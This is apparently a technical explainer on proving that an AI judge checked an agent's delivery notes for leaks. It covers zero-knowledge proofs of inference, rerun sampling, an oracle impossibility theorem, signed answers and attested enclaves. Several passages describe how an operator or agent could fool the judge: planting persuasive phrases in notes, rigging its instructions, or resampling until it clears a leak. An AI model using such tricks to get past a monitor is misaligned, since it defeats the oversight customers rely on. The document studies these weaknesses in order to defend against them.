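One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT prove one forward pass, so a long answer needs a new proof for every token, and each proof covers a longer text than the last. Recent systems prove the whole answer at once. A judge that replies with a single token, such as "clear", needs only one pass with either kind of system.

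*zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to make a proof for 64 tokens on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 gigabytes of memory. The same machine generated the model's response in 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times faster. Such a quick response without a graphics card suggests a small model. Using more than 16 threads didn't make zkGPT any faster, so zkComposer divides the proof into parts to try to overcome this limit.

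Gopalakrishna cites a 2024 result in which proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took 15 minutes. At that rate, proving verdicts on all 200 notes would take 50 hours if each note is short enough for one run. Proving a single verdict with 500 tokens of reasons would take 125 hours if the prover had to prove a separate run for each token.

These figures cast doubt on Garden's estimate that proving a language model's run costs $1,000 to $10,000 or more, and he gives no source for it. A 15-minute proof would cost $1,000 only on a machine that rents for $4,000 an hour. His estimate may be more accurate for a long answer from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But by his own figures, proving only the verdict is 200,000 to 2 million times cheaper, so his claim of "6+ orders of magnitude" holds only near the top of that range.

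*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, rates proofs of inference "Requires R&D". None of the four vendors it covers sells them, and for the largest models the extra computation is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. But if a small model can sort delivery notes reliably, the operator could probably prove its verdicts every month.

### Running the model twice

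The output-matching proof in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* avoids most of this work because it covers only the comparison with a second run. A second party performs that run, and the customer has to take it on trust. The paper reports that verification takes 13.8 milliseconds in the version of its framework that includes this proof, not counting the time to make the proof or run the model again.

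An honest operator can also fail an exact comparison, because commercial language models don't always give the same output for the same input. In the paper's tests, which made 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, reproducibility differed between models by a factor of 5.8. One-word verdicts reduce the problem, since small numerical differences change the verdict only when the model is almost undecided.

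The second party doesn't have to repeat every run. Suppose a dishonest operator takes a share ε of the verdicts from another model, and that rerunning the declared model would expose each of them. Then n random reruns miss them all with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the customer accepts a risk α of being fooled, n successful reruns limit the share to

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n),

which is the bound in the paper. After 20 successful reruns, the customer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 14 percent of the verdicts came from another model. After 59 reruns, the figure is about 5 percent.

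### A correct run can give a wrong opinion

Even a perfect proof of inference shows only which model gave the verdict. The model may still miss a debt that a note hints at. The agent may also write something in the note that sways the model, such as "the client has agreed to share this", and the proof will be valid even though the agent manipulated the verdict.

The operator can also influence the verdict through the judge's instructions, unless the public input fixes them. A model told to reply "clear" will usually do so. The operator can exploit randomness too, because language models often choose their words partly at random. If the judge clears a leaking note in 5 percent of runs, an operator that can repeat the run will get a "clear" after 20 attempts on average, and can prove that run. The customer should require a setting without randomness, or supply its own random number after the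 log root is fixed.

Testing the judge gives the customer some evidence of its quality. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an insurer that uses a secret model to justify its decisions on claims, and an auditor who wants to know how accurate the model is on a data set the auditor chooses. The insurer can prove the accuracy without disclosing the model. Similarly, the customer could label some sample notes, and the operator could prove how well the judge does on them. That proof and the proof about the real notes must refer to the same committed model, and the samples must resemble the real notes.

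A judge with a good score can still be too unreliable for a strict rule. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of harmless notes and 95 percent of leaking ones, and its errors are independent. If all 200 notes are harmless, it will flag about ten. The chance that it clears every note is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000, so an honest operator could almost never prove that the judge cleared every note. A rule that allowed 20 flagged notes would solve this, but several real leaks could be among the 20.

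### Why an outside judge is harder to include

A prover can turn a model into equations because it has the parameters, but it can't do this with a lawyer, a laboratory test or a web service whose code is secret. Chiesa and colleagues call such a source of answers an oracle, which a program can query but can't inspect. They prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that consults an oracle.

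Suppose the operator claims that a certain lawyer would clear all 200 delivery notes. To ask the lawyer, the customer would have to show her the notes, which the customer isn't supposed to see.

To turn this into a theorem, Chiesa and colleagues use a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row's label is a possible secret. The oracle answers questions such as "Which bit is in row w, column i?" The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label. In their comparison with drug discovery, a label is the structure of a molecule, a column is a laboratory test and a zero means that the molecule passed.

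Somebody who knows the label can check the row with m questions. Somebody who doesn't would have to guess, and each guess is right with probability only 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 2, a table and an altered copy might look like this:

| Row label | Real table | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 01 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| 10 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| 11 | 0 1 | 0 1 |

Now suppose a proof system existed that accepted true claims, rejected false ones and kept the label secret.

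1. The real table has no row of zeros, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks the label 10 at random and runs the honest prover's software with it, but answers the software's questions from the altered copy.
2. The verifier asks the real oracle. Because the claim is false, the verifier should reject.
3. Imagine next that the altered copy is the real table. The claim is now true and the prover is honest, but it sends exactly the same messages. This time, the verifier should accept.
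4. The tables differ only in row 10. A verifier that asks nothing about this row receives the same messages and the same answers in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. To be right both times, it must ask about row 10.

But it can ask about row 10 only if it knows the label, which is the secret. If the table is large, it couldn't have guessed the label, so it must have learned the label from the prover.

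The theorem also limits how well a system can do if it is allowed some errors. Let α be the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim, β the chance that it accepts a false one, and ε the chance that somebody can recover a valid label from what the verifier saw. Then

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)^(2ᵐ),

where the right-hand side is the probability that a random table has no row of zeros. It exceeds 0.36 for large tables. If α and β are negligible, the secret therefore leaks more than a third of the time.

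Giving the verifier more time doesn't help, because the argument holds however long the verifier runs. Weakening the privacy requirement doesn't help either, because the theorem also rules out systems that may reveal parts of the secret but not enough for anyone to recover a complete witness.

However, this result is about computations in general, and its proof relies on an oracle with random answers. Particular cases can be much easier. If the agent may use only 50 standard phrases in its notes, the customer can ask the lawyer about all 50 in advance. The operator then proves that every note consists of approved phrases, so nobody has to ask the lawyer about a secret note. The theorem also doesn't apply to a judge model with known parameters, because the prover can prove the model's computation instead of treating it as an oracle.

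### Debate doesn't restore privacy

Some researchers propose debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a verifier decides. The method assumes that one of the systems is honest. Having a second system lets the verifier check some claims with far less work than with a single prover.

Debate between two systems doesn't solve the privacy problem, as Chiesa and colleagues show. If both systems know the delivery notes, the dishonest one can send them to the verifier. If only the system defending the claim knows them, the notes have to stay hidden from the opponent and the verifier even if those two cooperate. But one program could play both of those roles, and it would then be an ordinary verifier facing a single prover. A private debate about the table of bits would therefore also provide a private proof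 about it, which the theorem rules out.

### Signed answers

The customer can't check the lawyer's answer without asking the question. A signature gets around this. When the operator asks a question q, the lawyer returns her answer a together with

σ = Sign(sk, (q, a)),

where sk is her secret key. Anyone with her public key can check the signature without asking her again. The operator then proves that it holds the notes and a list of signed answers for which two things are true:

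- the agreed program, run on the notes, asks exactly the listed questions and returns "satisfied" when it receives the listed answers;
- every signature is valid under the lawyer's public key.

Checking these conditions is an ordinary computation that doesn't involve the lawyer, so existing proof systems can handle it. To prove a false claim, the operator would have to forge the lawyer's signature on an answer she never gave. The customer sees neither the questions nor the individual answers.

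Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation that consults an oracle, with an efficient prover and fast verification. They need no trusted setup, and their only cryptographic assumption is that collision-resistant hash functions exist. The customer must also trust the judge to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret.

Their construction is meant to show that the method is possible, and they say a modern hash-based proof system would make it efficient. With RISC Zero, checking 200 RSA signatures would take about 14 million cycles, or roughly half an hour on a processor. Proving zkGPT's run on 200 notes of 64 tokens each would take about eight hours on the much larger machine.

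The judge sees every question, so this method hides the notes from the customer but not from the judge. The operator has to trust the judge with the notes, and the customer has to trust the judge's honesty. An outside law firm with a duty of confidentiality might satisfy both.

In the theorem, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a person may not. If the lawyer objects to a note on Monday, the operator could ask again on Friday and use only the second answer. She should therefore keep a record of her answers and refuse to sign two different answers to the same question. The operator gains nothing by showing her an edited note, as long as the program builds each question from the committed log entry.

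If one lawyer reads all 200 notes, she could sign a statement that the notes under this log root comply, and the operator wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is more useful when a rule combines several people's answers. If two of three reviewers must clear each note, for example, the operator can prove that every note passed without revealing who objected. The operator can also divide the notes among several firms so that no outsider reads them all.

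When the judge is a program, trusted hardware can sign its answers. *KNOX* (2026) describes a test environment for regulators that runs AI models in enclaves. For each prompt, the environment produces an attested list of the applicable regulations, the expected tool calls and the permitted system calls. It then records every action and verdict in an attested graph, which regulators can check without seeing the model's parameters. KNOX uses attestation rather than zero-knowledge proofs, but an operator could use such attested verdicts as the signed answers in a proof. Anyone who stole an attestation key could sign false verdicts.

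### Using a model and a person together

The table compares the three designs for the 200 delivery notes. The times for inference assume one forward pass per note, and none of the figures includes the work of tying the notes to the log root.

| What the operator proves | Work for 200 notes | How a leaking note could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict follows from the findings | about $1 | the judge missed the leak, or somebody invented the findings |
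| A stated model gave the verdict | about 8 hours for a small model; 50 hours for 13 billion parameters, at the 2024 speed | the model was wrong, or the note misled it |
| A judge signed the answer | about half an hour of proving, plus the judge's time | the judge was careless, mistaken or dishonest |

An operator could combine all three. A small model would judge every note, and the operator would prove that the model produced those judgments. A lawyer would then read the notes that the model flagged and sign her answers. The operator would also prove that either the model or the lawyer had cleared each note.

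With the 95 percent accurate model from the earlier example, the lawyer would read about ten notes instead of 200, and an honest operator could pass. The model would still miss one leak in twenty. To catch missed leaks, the customer could draw a sample of the notes that the model cleared, and the lawyer could read those too. If one of 190 cleared notes contains a leak, a sample of 30 will include it about 16 percent of the time.
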